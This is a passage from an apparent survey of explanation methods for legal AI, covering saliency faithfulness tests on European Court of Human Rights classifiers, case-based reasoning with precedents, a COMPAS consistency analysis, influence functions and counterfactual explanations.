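| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random selection | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
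| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

MaRC scores clearly highest on the first two measures, but those are roughly the quantities it maximises. ISR searches for passages whose removal changes the prediction. As expected, it does well on comprehensiveness, but it does no better than chance on sufficiency. High scores show that the selected text affects the classifier. They are weaker evidence that the text played the same role when the classifier processed the whole document, because both methods search among altered texts for ones that produce the desired output.

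Removing random passages gives a comprehensiveness of 0.45, so LIME's 0.46 is barely better than random selection. Integrated gradients and attention do no better than random selection on either of the first two measures. Yet the classifier reaches an F1 score of 0.73 on the passages selected by attention, close to its score on the full text, and only 0.58 on those selected by MaRC. The F1 columns measure whether the classifier predicts the case correctly, while the other two measure its confidence in its original prediction, so a method can do well on one and badly on the other.

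### The lawyers' verdict

A lawyer (Expert A) marked the facts that supported the outcome in ten cases where the Court had found a violation, five on the right to a fair trial and five on private and family life. A second lawyer (Expert B) then read only the passages selected by MaRC, ISR and Expert A in turn, and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were enough to conclude that one had occurred. MaRC's passages failed both tests in seven of the ten cases, and ISR's failed both in nine.

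The main complaint was that the passages made no sense. ISR extracted 25 fragments, such as "agreement . 7 . on", from *Malayevy v. Russia*, a dispute over a flat in Moscow. Expert B called them "just random words". Expert A had chosen whole paragraphs or long uninterrupted parts of them, but these totaled only 3,959 tokens over the ten cases, compared with 5,183 for MaRC.

The *Malayevy* fragments show how little can be learned about faithfulness from Expert B's verdict. Fourteen of the 25 contain the end of one sentence, a paragraph number and the first word or two of the next sentence. Expert B's verdict would be the same whether the classifier really draws on paragraph breaks, which would be an important and embarrassing finding, or the scores simply concentrate on punctuation, in which case ISR has found nothing.

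Both methods are also weakened by the format of their passages. A dozen tokens that break off mid-sentence will not persuade a lawyer, even if they include the decisive fact. Expert B noticed that key terms sometimes fell just outside the highlighted text. Expanding every passage to the full sentence would be an easy fix, and it would help distinguish objections to where the passages were cut from objections to their content.

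The study used only ten cases and one final judge, a small sample that Namazov and colleagues attribute to the cost of expert time. MaRC failed in seven cases and ISR in nine, but the 95% confidence interval for MaRC's failure rate runs from about 35% to 93%, so the difference is no evidence that MaRC is better. All ten cases were violations, so the experts never saw an explanation of a predicted non-violation.

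In an earlier round, a team of legal experts judged single passages from five other cases, after several pilots and joint revisions of the guidelines. By majority vote, they found that 13 of 159 MaRC passages and 8 of 170 ISR passages supported the outcome. Their agreement was 0.73 for MaRC and 0.53 for ISR, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This is moderate at best, even though the experts had trained a good deal and the answer was nearly always "no".

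Language models could not replace the experts. Namazov and colleagues had three older open models, from the Llama, Mixtral and Gemma families, make the same judgements as Expert B. The best agreement was 0.40, where 0 is again chance. The confidence interval was wide, from 0.05 to 0.71, because there were only 30 sets of passages to judge. Newer models may agree more closely with the expert, but they would still be judging plausibility.

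### A conflicting test of faithfulness

Methods that select more text have an advantage on some measures, so Namazov and colleagues added a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". For every method, it masks the same share of top-scoring tokens in both the training and test cases, then trains a new classifier on what is left. It repeats this with increasingly large shares. If a method's top-scoring tokens are the important ones, performance should drop steeply after the first few removals.

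Attention ranked best on ROAR. Model performance also dropped substantially with MaRC and ISR, but ISR beat MaRC, so the ranking of these two methods depends on the test. Namazov and colleagues suspect that both do worse on ROAR because they select spans of text, while ROAR removes individual tokens.

A more basic reason for the conflict is that the metrics test different classifiers. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness test the original classifier, but on texts with words removed, which are unlike anything it was trained on. ROAR avoids this problem by retraining, which produces a different classifier. If the original relied on the name of the respondent state and the new one can do just as well with the name of a city, performance stays flat, and ROAR gives a low score to a method that correctly highlighted the state. A steep drop in performance shows that the removed words were useful for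 predicting outcomes, but it does not quite show that the original classifier used them.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes this as a general problem. Researchers measure faithfulness in many ways that are not equivalent, so anyone choosing an explanation method first needs a way to choose between the measures. The original classifier is the one that matters to a court, and this favours the first kind of test despite its odd inputs.

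### Explanations from partial information

The best agreement with lawyers comes from a method that doesn't alter the input at all. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, ask how well someone could guess an AI system's output after seeing only part of the text. A word is important if seeing it should change the guess a lot. They fit one simple formula to all the documents together, hiding tokens at random as they go:

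$$C(x) \approx F\Big(\sum_{j \in J} f(x_j) + G\Big)$$

Here $C(x)$ is the system's output for document $x$, and $J$ is the set of tokens that remain visible. The term $f(x_j)$ is the importance of token $j$, $G$ is the best guess when no tokens are visible, and $F$ turns the sum into a probability. The formula has to hold as closely as possible for every choice of $J$.

One test compared four saliency methods, Rule of Thumb, SHAP, integrated gradients and LIME, on a RoBERTa model that predicts whether Indian courts allow an appeal. Law students had marked the passages they thought responsible for each judgment. A method's score is roughly the chance that it gives a marked passage higher importance than an unmarked one, so guessing gives 0.50. Over 101 cases, Rule of Thumb scored 0.77, SHAP 0.74, integrated gradients 0.65 and LIME 0.62, while randomly assigned importance scored 0.47.

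These figures are much better than the near-zero correlations for Strasbourg, but the task is easier. The Strasbourg models are given only the facts, while the example that Rawal and colleagues print includes the judge's own reasoning, down to the conclusion that the company can't deduct the payment from its taxes. A model given this text hardly has to predict anything, and students and saliency methods will naturally both pick the sentences that reveal the answer.

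The researchers also dropped every case the model got wrong, because the students had explained the real outcome, not the model's prediction. That is reasonable for their comparison, but it removes the cases in which a party most needs an explanation. They acknowledge that a higher score means closer agreement with law students, not necessarily a better explanation. On another measure of agreement, the lead over SHAP shrinks to 0.01 (0.77 against 0.76).

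Rule of Thumb is faster than SHAP, especially after the first explanation. On a laptop, its first explanation took 1,160 seconds and each further one took less than a tenth of a millisecond, while SHAP took about 1,320 seconds every time. An outsider can also use it with a set of past decisions and no access to the system.

But the formula is a surrogate, and it has the same weakness as the rules extracted for COMPAS. It gives a high score to anything that correlates with the output, whether or not the system used it. Rawal and colleagues consider this an advantage, and in another experiment they score the race and gender of job applicants even though the system never received them as separate inputs. A high score for a passage in a judgment therefore means that the passage helps predict the model's output. That may be enough for a regulator looking for suspicious patterns, but not for a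 litigant who wants to know what caused a prediction.

### Debiasing changes the explanations but not the bias

If explanations reflected a model's reasons, a change in them might alert an auditor that the model had become more or less fair. El Kacemi and colleagues tested this on their LEGAL-BERT model for ECtHR cases. During training, they added a penalty that pushes apart the model's internal representations of opposites related to warmth and competence, two dimensions psychologists use to describe stereotypes. They trained each version five times with different random starting points.

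The penalty did not make the model fairer. The gap in predicted violations between cases that mention ethnic minorities and other cases went from 0.119 to 0.117, and the gap for gender terms went from 0.149 to 0.156. The F1 score fell only slightly, from 0.670 to 0.656, but the SHAP explanations got worse in all five runs. With the top 5% of tokens kept, sufficiency rose from 0.128 to 0.170 (lower is better).

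A control experiment then paired the same words at random, so the pairs no longer reflected stereotypes. Sufficiency rose from 0.123 to 0.162, almost the same increase, and fairness again stayed flat. An auditor who looked only at the explanations would have concluded that the model's treatment of minorities had changed in an important way, even though any arbitrary penalty of this kind has the same effect.

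El Kacemi and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Brandl and colleagues on the same court, in which debiasing barely changed the sufficiency of the explanations (scores between 77.0 and 78.8, compared with 77.4 without debiasing) and didn't consistently make the models fairer. One study measured fairness by terms in the text and the other by whether the respondent state was in Eastern Europe, so the lack of improvement is not limited to one definition of fairness.

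The claim that the explanations became less faithful has weaker support. In the unmodified model, keeping 10% of the tokens gives almost the same sufficiency as keeping 1% (0.128 and 0.129). If the prediction depended mainly on the top-ranked tokens, keeping ten times as many should improve the score. SHAP also scored up to 512 tokens from only 128 altered copies of each text, which is very few, although the scores for integrated gradients, which needs no such copies, moved in the same direction. The penalty may have mostly changed how the model responds to text that is 90% to 99% masked. The lesson for auditors still holds, because they would be reading the same scores.

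### Bad explanations or non-legal cues

The most direct way to show that a model relies on a non-legal cue is to change only that cue. *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction* (2024) does this for models that predict rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, replacing the name of the lower court in each case with the name of another. The name takes up about 7 words in a text of 350, but replacing it reversed some predictions.

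Some lower courts may well have their decisions overturned more often than others, so a lower court's name can make a model more accurate, but it is not a reason to allow or dismiss a particular appeal. If a saliency method highlighted the court's name in one of the reversed cases, it would be describing the model correctly, but a lawyer would mark it as wrong. The same study found that more accurate models did not give explanations closer to expert judgements, which is what we would expect if some of the extra accuracy comes from cues like the court's name.

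The evidence suggests that the poor results from integrated gradients are due to the method itself. On Namazov and colleagues' classifier, it was no better than random selection at finding text that affected the model's confidence. Staliūnaitė and colleagues used the same method on a similar LEGAL-BERT model, so the mismatch they found between its scores and the Court's references is weak evidence of what that model relied on. The low score on rejected claims and the erasure of "reasonable time" are better evidence that these models don't reason like lawyers, because neither depends on a saliency score. The near-zero correlations, which are often cited instead, do.

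Either fault, or both together, could explain the MaRC results. The passages MaRC highlights clearly affect the classifier, but Expert B found most of them unconvincing. A simple experiment to help settle the question would be to delete the paragraphs that Expert A marked, along with any others that repeat the same facts, and run the classifier again. If it still predicts a violation with the same confidence, its prediction did not depend on the facts a lawyer relies on, and a faithful saliency method would not have highlighted them as decisive. If its confidence falls sharply, the classifier was using those facts and MaRC failed to show it.

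## Past cases as explanations

Lawyers defend a decision by citing earlier ones, so explanations that cite past cases suit the way they already work. But a tool can pick a case because it resembles the new one, and so can serve as an argument for the output, or because it influenced the model during training, and so helped cause the output.

The invented detention model shows that a past case can serve as a precedent for a model's advice without having influenced the model. Its formula was written by hand, not learned from data, so no past case influenced it, but a file of past defendants can still supply a precedent for everything it advises.

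### Nearest cases

The simplest method looks for the past cases most like the new one. Suppose the court's file holds one defendant of each of the other seven types, and the court followed the model's advice each time. The new defendant has a pending charge and an earlier failure to appear, and is under 25. Three past defendants differ from this one in a single fact:

| Past defendant | Differs in | Outcome |
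| --- | --- | --- |
| Pending charge, failure to appear, 25 or over | Age | Detained |
| Pending charge, no failure to appear, under 25 | Failure to appear | Released |
| No pending charge, failure to appear, under 25 | Pending charge | Released |

Among the nearest cases, release outnumbers detention two to one, but the model's recommendation is detention. Counting differences gives age as much weight as each of the other two facts, although age never changes this model's recommendation.

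Suppose we instead weight each fact by its occlusion score (0.50 for the pending charge, 0.40 for the failure to appear and 0.10 for age). The detained defendant is now at a distance of 0.10, and the two released defendants are at 0.40 and 0.50. The nearest case now agrees with the model, but only because we took the weights from the model's own formula. The explanation therefore lies in the weights, which are hidden from a reader who is shown only the nearest case. Whoever chooses the similarity measure can also, within limits, determine which case is presented as the precedent.

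### HYPO and CATO

Research on AI and law has a more careful way of comparing cases, which starts from the side that each fact favours. Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland built HYPO in the late 1980s for disputes over trade secrets in the United States. It stores each case as a set of factors for the plaintiff, a set of factors for the defendant, and the result. Prakken (2025), in *AI & Law models of case-based reasoning and their applications*, reproduces one of its exchanges:

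1. The plaintiff cites *Bryce*, which a plaintiff won. In both cases the plaintiff took security measures and the defendant knew that the information was confidential.
2. The defendant distinguishes *Bryce*. There, the defendant had agreed not to disclose the information and the products were identical. Here, the information can also be reverse-engineered.
3. The defendant cites *Robinson* as a counterexample. A defendant won that case after the plaintiff disclosed information during negotiations.
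4. The plaintiff distinguishes *Robinson*, where there were no security measures and the defendant did not know that the information was confidential.

HYPO generates the arguments for both sides but does not decide which should win. CATO, which Vincent Aleven and Ashley developed in the 1990s, adds a hierarchy that links factors to more general issues. For example, security measures and a promise not to disclose both count as efforts to keep the secret. A plaintiff who received no such promise can therefore downplay the difference from *Bryce* by pointing to the security measures.

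### Precedents that force a decision

In 2011 the philosopher John Horty worked out when a precedent leaves no room for distinguishing. His answer uses a fortiori reasoning: if a weaker case won, a stronger one must win too. Let $G$ be the factors of a precedent decided for side $s$, and $N$ the factors of the new case. A superscript $s$ picks out the factors that favour $s$, and $\bar{s}$ those that favour the other side. The precedent forces a decision for $s$ when

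$$G^{s} \subseteq N^{s} \quad \text{and} \quad N^{\bar{s}} \subseteq G^{\bar{s}}$$

The new case must have every factor for $s$ that the precedent had, and no factor against $s$ that the precedent lacked.

In the detention model, all three facts favour detention. The detained defendant aged 25 or over had a pending charge and a failure to appear. The new defendant has both and is also young, so this precedent forces detention. The two released defendants' cases do not force release, because each had one fewer factor for detention than the new defendant. A fortiori reasoning therefore reaches the same result as the model, which counting differences did not. It requires knowing only which outcome each fact favours, not how strongly.

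Two precedents can force opposite results, which makes the collection of cases inconsistent. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives a small example of such a conflict and concludes that the factors alone leave the answer uncertain. A lawyer would ask which court decided each case and when.

### Citing precedents for a black box

In *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, Prakken and Ratsma (2022) use these ideas to explain the output of a black-box model. Their method needs the model's training cases and its output for the new case, but no access to its internals. It treats the output as a decision to defend and draws precedents from the training cases. It selects them for their similarity to the new case, not for their effect on the model.

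In their example, the defendant bribed an employee to get a trade secret. The plaintiff had taken security measures but had also told outsiders, and the product can be reverse-engineered. The output to be explained is that the plaintiff wins. There are two precedents:

- **Won by the plaintiff:** deception, security measures, information obtainable elsewhere, disclosure to outsiders.
- **Won by the defendant:** bribery, information obtainable elsewhere, disclosure to outsiders.

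Neither precedent forces a result, so the method plays out a debate:

1. The proponent of the output cites the plaintiff's precedent.
2. The opponent objects that there was no deception this time and that reverse engineering is new, or cites the defendant's precedent.
3. The proponent replies that bribery is a dishonest method much like deception, and that reverse engineering is just another way of obtaining the information elsewhere.
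4. With these substitutions, the plaintiff's precedent has the same factors as the new case, which also answers the defendant's precedent.

The debate shows readers which claims they would have to accept for the output to be right, such as that bribery is as bad as deception, and lawyers can argue about those claims.

However, Prakken and Ratsma also prove that the proponent can win whenever there is a past case to cite for the output and every objection has a reply. A reply may be empty, meaning that the difference doesn't matter. Suppose a faulty detention model advised releasing the new defendant. The method could cite the released defendant who was under 25 with a pending charge, and answer the objection about the failure to appear with an empty reply. Prakken and Ratsma admit that such a justification is weak, but the user can see from it that the output contradicts the precedents.

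The method was tested on data about telecom customers, mushrooms and university applicants, none of it legal. On the full datasets, a case had on average between 77 and 106 equally good precedents, so the choice of one is largely arbitrary. More than 90% of the cases had a precedent with no relevant differences, so the opponent had no grounds for distinguishing it.

In the telecom data, a classifier had a supporting past case for 96.9% of its correct predictions and 93.5% of its wrong ones, so having one was little evidence that a prediction was right. Customers with similar profiles often behave differently, and a large file nearly always contains one who fits the prediction. The method gave a better warning of wrong predictions for the university applicants, where the figures were 95.1% and 68.8%.

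A later refinement by Joeri Peters and colleagues, which Prakken describes, addresses this by scoring how authoritative a precedent is. The score is the share of cases that had the same outcome as the precedent, among all cases at least as strong for that outcome. For example, if the cited defendant was detained, and the court detained 60 of the 100 defendants who had at least as much against them, the precedent scores 0.60. A reader who sees this score next to the citation knows that 40% of the cases at least as strong went the other way.

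Because the method fixes a direction for each fact, it can't represent a fact that favours detention for some defendants and release for others. Prakken and Ratsma therefore doubt that it suits models with complicated interactions between facts, which are the ones that most need explaining.

### How consistent are COMPAS scores?

Under the a fortiori principle, a defendant who is at least as risky as another on every fact should never get a lower score. van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) tested this on ProPublica's data in *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset*. In their illustration, a 30-year-old woman with one prior offence scores 5 and a 20-year-old man with four priors scores 8. Under the principle, a 25-year-old woman with two priors must score between 5 and 8.

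One study compared 11,671 assessments on five facts: age, age at first arrest, sex, number of priors, and whether the person had a partner. Only 0% to 14% of the scores were consistent with all the others, depending on the scale and the method for setting whether each fact raised or lowered risk. For each of the remaining scores, someone who looked at least as risky on all five facts had a lower score, or someone who looked no riskier had a higher one.

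van Woerkom and colleagues think the likely reason is that COMPAS uses inputs missing from the data, such as drug problems. The test is also very strict, because a single conflicting assessment makes a score inconsistent. In Prakken and Ratsma's telecom data, consistency fell from 84% with 500 customers to 48% with 7,032, although removing about 11% of the larger file would have made it fully consistent. So the low figures are not good evidence that COMPAS scores people erratically. They do show that precedents based on the public facts cannot justify its scores.

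COMPAS also recommends a supervision level from 1 to 4, based mainly on its risk scores, which are in the data. These recommendations were 84% consistent when the researchers used the raw scores and 100% consistent when they used the 1–10 scores. Rounding can hide differences between people but should never create them, so consistency should not have risen.

The cause was an error in the data. One man had a raw recidivism score of 0.14 and a 7 on the 1–10 scale, while another had a lower raw score of 0.11 but an 8. No single set of cut-off points can produce both. van Woerkom and colleagues could not tell whether someone had converted the scores wrongly, used several scales or mixed up people's records. They believe the many earlier studies of this dataset had missed the problem. ProPublica's own analysis used the 1–10 scores.

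The result depends heavily on the chosen directions. The researchers had assumed that a higher risk score always supports closer supervision. When a linear regression set the directions instead, consistency on the 1–10 scores fell from 100% to 22%, probably because the risk scores overlap so much that the regression gave one of them a negative weight.

### Cases that shaped the model

To find the training cases that influenced a prediction, we could remove one case, retrain the model and see what changes. With thousands of training cases this is far too slow. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang introduced for this purpose in 2017, estimate the effect without retraining:

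$$I(z, z') = -\,\nabla \ell_{z'}(\theta^\star)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_{z}(\theta^\star)$$

Here $z$ is a training case, $z'$ the new case, $\theta^\star$ the model's trained parameters and $\ell$ its error on a case. The gradient $\nabla$ measures how the error changes with each parameter, and the matrix $H$ describes how sharply the training error curves around $\theta^\star$. The product $-H^{-1}\nabla \ell_{z}$ estimates how the parameters would shift if $z$ counted slightly more in training. Multiplying this shift by $\nabla \ell_{z'}$ gives the estimated change in the error on the new case. A negative result means that extra weight on $z$ would reduce that error.

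For example, a very crude model might predict the same sentence for everyone, the average of five past sentences of 2, 4, 5, 7 and 12 months, which is 6 months. The error is half the squared difference between the prediction and the actual sentence, which makes $H$ equal to 1. If the new sentence is 7 months, the past sentence of 7 months has an influence of $-(6-7)(6-7) = -1$, and the one of 12 months has an influence of $-(6-7)(6-12) = -6$. The longest sentence influences the prediction six times as much as the one that matches the new case exactly, because it is further from the average and so shifts it more.

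For a neural network, the result is only an estimate. The formula gives the effect of slightly changing a case's weight in training, not of removing the case, and it assumes that training ended at an exact minimum of the loss.

In *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, Josef Valvoda and Ryan Cotterell applied influence functions to models that predict rulings of the European Court of Human Rights. They ranked the training cases by their influence on each new case and compared the ranking with two sets of precedents: the cases that the Court cited in its judgment, and the much broader set of all past cases with the same claims. The table gives the rank correlations for a LEGAL-BERT model that predicts whether there was a violation.

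| Past case and new case | Cited by the Court | All with the same claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both violations | 0.013 | 0.180 |
| Both non-violations | 0.003 | 0.027 |
| Past violation, new non-violation | −0.003 | −0.026 |
| Past non-violation, new violation | −0.002 | −0.023 |

The highest figure for any of their four models is 0.180, from the broad set. It indicates that a predicted violation depends somewhat on earlier violations of the same rights, as it would with any trained classifier. It is not evidence that the model found the precedents a judge would use.

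For the cases that the Court cited, the correlation never exceeds 0.013. But cited cases are so rare that even a perfect ranking would have a low correlation. If the Court cites one of 8,000 training cases, a ranking that puts this case first has a correlation of only about 0.02. The number of cited cases among the hundred most influential would be more informative. Valvoda and Cotterell also used a measure based on retrieving precedents, and report that it confirms the same trends.

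The comparison between types of precedent is more useful. Judges also cite cases to distinguish them, and the influence scores have almost no relation to these cases. A version of the model that predicts three outcomes had a slightly higher F1 score (0.68 against 0.67) but matched the Court's precedents less well, with an overall correlation of 0.085 instead of 0.157.

Valvoda and Cotterell then selected precedents that fitted the outcome the model had predicted, rather than the Court's ruling. The correlation fell from 0.157 to 0.032, which they take as further evidence that the model doesn't follow precedent. The formula may partly explain the drop. It measures the error on the new case against the Court's ruling, so when the model is wrong, the scores show which past cases would have helped or hindered the right answer. An applicant who wants to know what led to a wrong prediction would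 need scores calculated for the predicted outcome.

### Prototypes

A model can also compare each new text with stored examples, called prototypes, and base its prediction on the distances. Because the prototypes are part of the calculation, no separate method is needed to estimate which examples mattered. Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues (2023) built such a model in *Prototype-Based Interpretability for Legal Citation Prediction*, but it predicts which provisions of the US Code a passage should cite, not which past cases.

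The study used 175,741 federal court documents. For each provision, the method converts the passages that cite it into lists of numbers, groups similar ones and finds the centre of each group. If a real passage lies close enough to the centre, that passage becomes the prototype. Otherwise, the prototype is the centre itself, which doesn't correspond to any text a court wrote. With an ordinarily trained model, only one prototype per provision was a real passage.

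Three legal experts rated how relevant the provision was to the case in four examples from an early run. The average rating was 1.5 on a scale from 1 (irrelevant) to 3 (highly relevant). The experts blamed the choice of provisions, many of which concerned procedural matters such as legal fees and had little to do with the argument. Of the 20 most cited provisions, 15 were procedural. Luo and colleagues removed the procedural provisions for a second task with 45 provisions, but the experts did not rate the final model's prototypes.

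Using prototypes barely changed the F1 score on the 45 substantive provisions, which was 69.5% without them and 69.3% with them. Adding the text of the provisions as further comparison points lowered the score to 65.9%, but raised it from 69.0% to 73.2% on the 20 mostly procedural provisions. When the researchers then masked the provision's keywords in the passages, the score on those 20 fell to 42.5%, so the "similarity" was probably in large part shared vocabulary.

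This is the same difficulty as with the nearest defendants. The model does use the distance to the prototype, but a lawyer can't tell from a distance between two lists of numbers how two passages are alike. They may share a legal issue or only a few words.

### Arguments that can be challenged

Prajescu and Confalonieri argue that argument-based explanations suit law better than rules or examples. Legal conclusions have exceptions, new facts can overturn them, and they often depend on how a court ranks competing values. A network in which some arguments attack others can represent all of this. An argument stands if the accepted arguments defeat everything that attacks it.

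In one of Prajescu and Confalonieri's examples, a driver hits a pedestrian who crossed at a red light. The driver argues that the pedestrian ran into the street unpredictably. The pedestrian replies that the driver had time to stop, was speeding and was distracted. The driver claims to have reacted as well as possible. Prajescu and Confalonieri conclude that the pedestrian wins, because the pedestrian has five compatible arguments and the driver has four.

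The standard theory looks for sets of arguments that defend themselves and cannot be enlarged without contradiction, rather than counting arguments. The listed attacks allow two such sets. In one, the pedestrian wins. In the other, the driver reacted as well as possible, and neither side's claim about who was at fault is accepted. The network therefore leaves the case open and shows that the outcome depends on whether the driver was distracted. That is useful to a judge, whereas a counting rule could let a party win by adding more arguments.

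The example supports part of their claim, since a list of important facts alone would not have shown where the dispute lay. But people wrote all the arguments in these examples by hand, and there was no AI model to explain. Prajescu and Confalonieri leave tests in real courts to future research.

A challenge to an explanation's arguments can change a decision only if those arguments produced it. In *An Application of Case-Based reasoning to Decision-Making in Dutch Administrative Law*, Nouwens, Borg and Prakken studied a system that produces its recommendations from past cases. It would help medical experts at the Dutch driving licence office decide who is fit to drive. The office had ruled out machine learning because it wanted decisions that could be explained. An applicant could remove the basis for a recommendation by showing that a cited case differs from their own in a relevant way.

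According to Prakken's figures for this experiment, the researchers used 80% of the 15,843 cases as precedents and the rest as tests. Choosing the most similar past case gave the right decision 92% of the time. A fortiori reasoning was right 70% of the time if the system answered "fit" whenever the precedents forced neither result or both, and 64% if it answered "unfit". Using the most similar case to settle those situations raised accuracy to 91%. Since one of the two default answers must be right in every unsettled case, the 70% and 64% figures imply that a fortiori reasoning alone settled only between about a third and a half of the cases. Numerical similarity decided the rest, so the problems of choosing a similarity measure remain.

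A challenge has much less effect when the arguments are added to a black box afterwards. Prakken and Ratsma accept that "the explanation can fully deviate from the way the prediction model works". Their method would defend a detention in the same way if the model's output were random. A defendant can defeat the argument by showing that the cited precedent differs from their case, but the model's score stays the same, and the software may have dozens of equally good precedents left to cite. The challenge matters only if the judge treats the failed argument as a reason to depart from the model's advice.

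## Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the model's output. The changed input need not match a real past case, and anyone with access to the model can check the explanation by making the change and running the model again. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving such explanations to everyone affected by an automated decision. In one of their examples, a lender refuses a borrower who earns £30,000 but would have approved the loan if the borrower had earned £45,000. The explanation is meant to help the borrower understand the refusal, contest it or do better next time, without the lender having to disclose the model. The EU's Court of Justice has since mentioned information of this kind as one possible way to explain an automated decision.

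### Searching for the smallest change

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights until its outputs fit the data. Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the input instead. For a person with data $x$, they look for altered data $x'$ that solve

$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here $f$ is the model, $y'$ the output the person wanted, and $d$ the distance between the altered data $x'$ and the real data. The first term penalises outputs far from $y'$, and the second penalises changes to the person's real data. The search starts from random values of $x'$ and raises $\lambda$ step by step until the output is close enough to $y'$. Different starting values can lead to different solutions, which can serve as alternative explanations.

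In the invented detention model, $f$ is the advice (1 for detain, 0 for release), $y'$ is 0, and $d$ is the number of facts changed. The defendant is under 25, has a pending charge, and has previously failed to appear in court.

| Change | New score | Advice | Value to minimise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.80 | detain | λ |
| No pending charge | 0.30 | release | 1 |
| No failure to appear | 0.40 | release | 1 |
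| 25 or over | 0.70 | detain | λ + 1 |
| No pending charge and no failure to appear | 0.20 | release | 2 |

When $\lambda$ is 0.5, changing nothing gives the lowest value, which leaves the advice at "detain". Once $\lambda$ is above 1, removing the pending charge and removing the failure to appear tie for the lowest value. Either change alone would have switched the advice to release, and the two explanations are equally short and equally true.

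Most real data mix units such as pounds and years, so the distance needs a common scale. Wachter and colleagues suggest

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

where $\text{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of fact $k$, a measure of how much it typically varies between people. Adding up absolute changes, rather than squared ones, favours solutions that change only a few facts.

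Their test on law students shows how much the choice of distance measure matters. A small network predicted first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and score on the LSAT, the law school admission test. The researchers then searched for the values each student would have needed to get an average prediction. With an unscaled distance, the search gave one student a grade average of 8.4 and another −1.6. It also assigned race values such as 0.3, although the data allowed only 0 for white and 1 for Black, so the researchers had to try the two valid values separately. The scaled distance produced readable results, such as that one Black student would have needed to be white and to have an LSAT score of 33.5 instead of 28.

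The suggested scale fails for a yes/no fact when more than half of the people share the same answer, because the median deviation is then zero. For a model like the detention model, somebody would often have to set the weights by hand.

### Who chooses the explanation

If the people who set up the search count a change to the pending charge as 2 and a change to the failure to appear as 1, the two explanations no longer tie, and the search returns only the one about the failure to appear. A defendant whose lawyer could show that the charge is about to be dropped would have needed the explanation about the charge.

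Lenders, too, have freedom in how they explain a decision. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) note that a year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's, so the two could explain the same refusal differently. A lender can also choose which loan to explain. The changes an applicant needs to get a high-interest loan may differ from those needed for a cheaper one, and the lender may prefer to describe the more profitable loan. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan want decision makers at least to disclose how they generate explanations.

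A single counterfactual can also suggest that the change it describes is the only way to get a different outcome. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes sufficient reasons from necessary ones and finds that nearly all existing methods produce sufficient ones. In the detention model, removing the pending charge is sufficient for release but not necessary. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several varied counterfactuals, which is easy for this model because it has only two short ones. A model with 137 inputs could have far too many to print, so someone would have to select which ones to present.

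### What a counterfactual establishes

A counterfactual found in this way comes from testing the model itself, so it is more reliable than LORE's counter-rules, which come from a surrogate and often failed when tested. But it covers only one point, so the borrower who would have qualified at £45,000 doesn't know what would happen at £44,000, or even at £50,000. Barocas and colleagues describe a model that favours applicants with two to four years in their job over those with five or more. With such a model, someone who overshoots the recommended value could be refused again.

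Counterfactuals can also prove that a model's output depends on race, but not that it is independent of race. In the law school test, the final counterfactuals changed the race of Black students but not of white students, although all the counterfactuals came from the same network. Wachter and colleagues recommend large-scale statistics instead for finding systematic bias.

Anyone who treats a counterfactual as advice also assumes that one fact can change while the others stay the same. Barocas and colleagues describe an applicant who needs a higher income. A better-paid job would raise the income but reset the length of employment, so the lender might refuse again. Waiting for a raise would increase both, so a smaller raise than the counterfactual specified might be enough. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out such connections, partly because accurate causal models are hard to build.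 They also wanted to help people find errors in their data, and the simplification is reasonable for that purpose because a typing error changes only one fact.

Later methods add realism by excluding impossible values and facts that nobody can change. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, contrasts telling a credit applicant "you would have been approved at 50 or younger" with actionable recourse, which is a step the applicant can take, such as cancelling credit cards. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe how Karimi and colleagues went further in 2021 by searching for the cheapest action instead of the nearest data:

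$$\min_{a \in A}\ \text{cost}(a) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x_a) = y'$$

Here $A$ is the set of actions open to the person, and $x_a$ is the person's data after action $a$ and all its side effects. This requires a causal model of how facts affect each other and an estimate of how burdensome each action would be for this person. To estimate that burden well, a lender might need to know about the applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to invade people's privacy to respect their choices.

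Recourse is of almost no use to the detained defendant. The defendant cannot undo a missed court date, the charge will probably still be pending at the bail hearing, and turning 25 would not change the advice.

Models also change over time. By the time a borrower has spent a year reaching the stated income, the lender may have retrained the model, and the threshold may be different. Wachter and colleagues suggest computing counterfactuals at the time of the decision or archiving a copy of the model, but these steps only preserve the explanation of the old decision. They also suggest that the lender could promise by contract to approve the loan if the borrower meets the stated terms within a set period, which would protect the borrower's effort.

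Finally, a change that alters a model's output may have little legal meaning. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) showed counterfactuals to eight American judges who already used the Public Safety Assessment. The tool has so few inputs that the researchers could try every possible change to a single fact. Any pending charge affects the tool's recommendation in the same way, however serious it is, but the judges wanted to know what the charge was.

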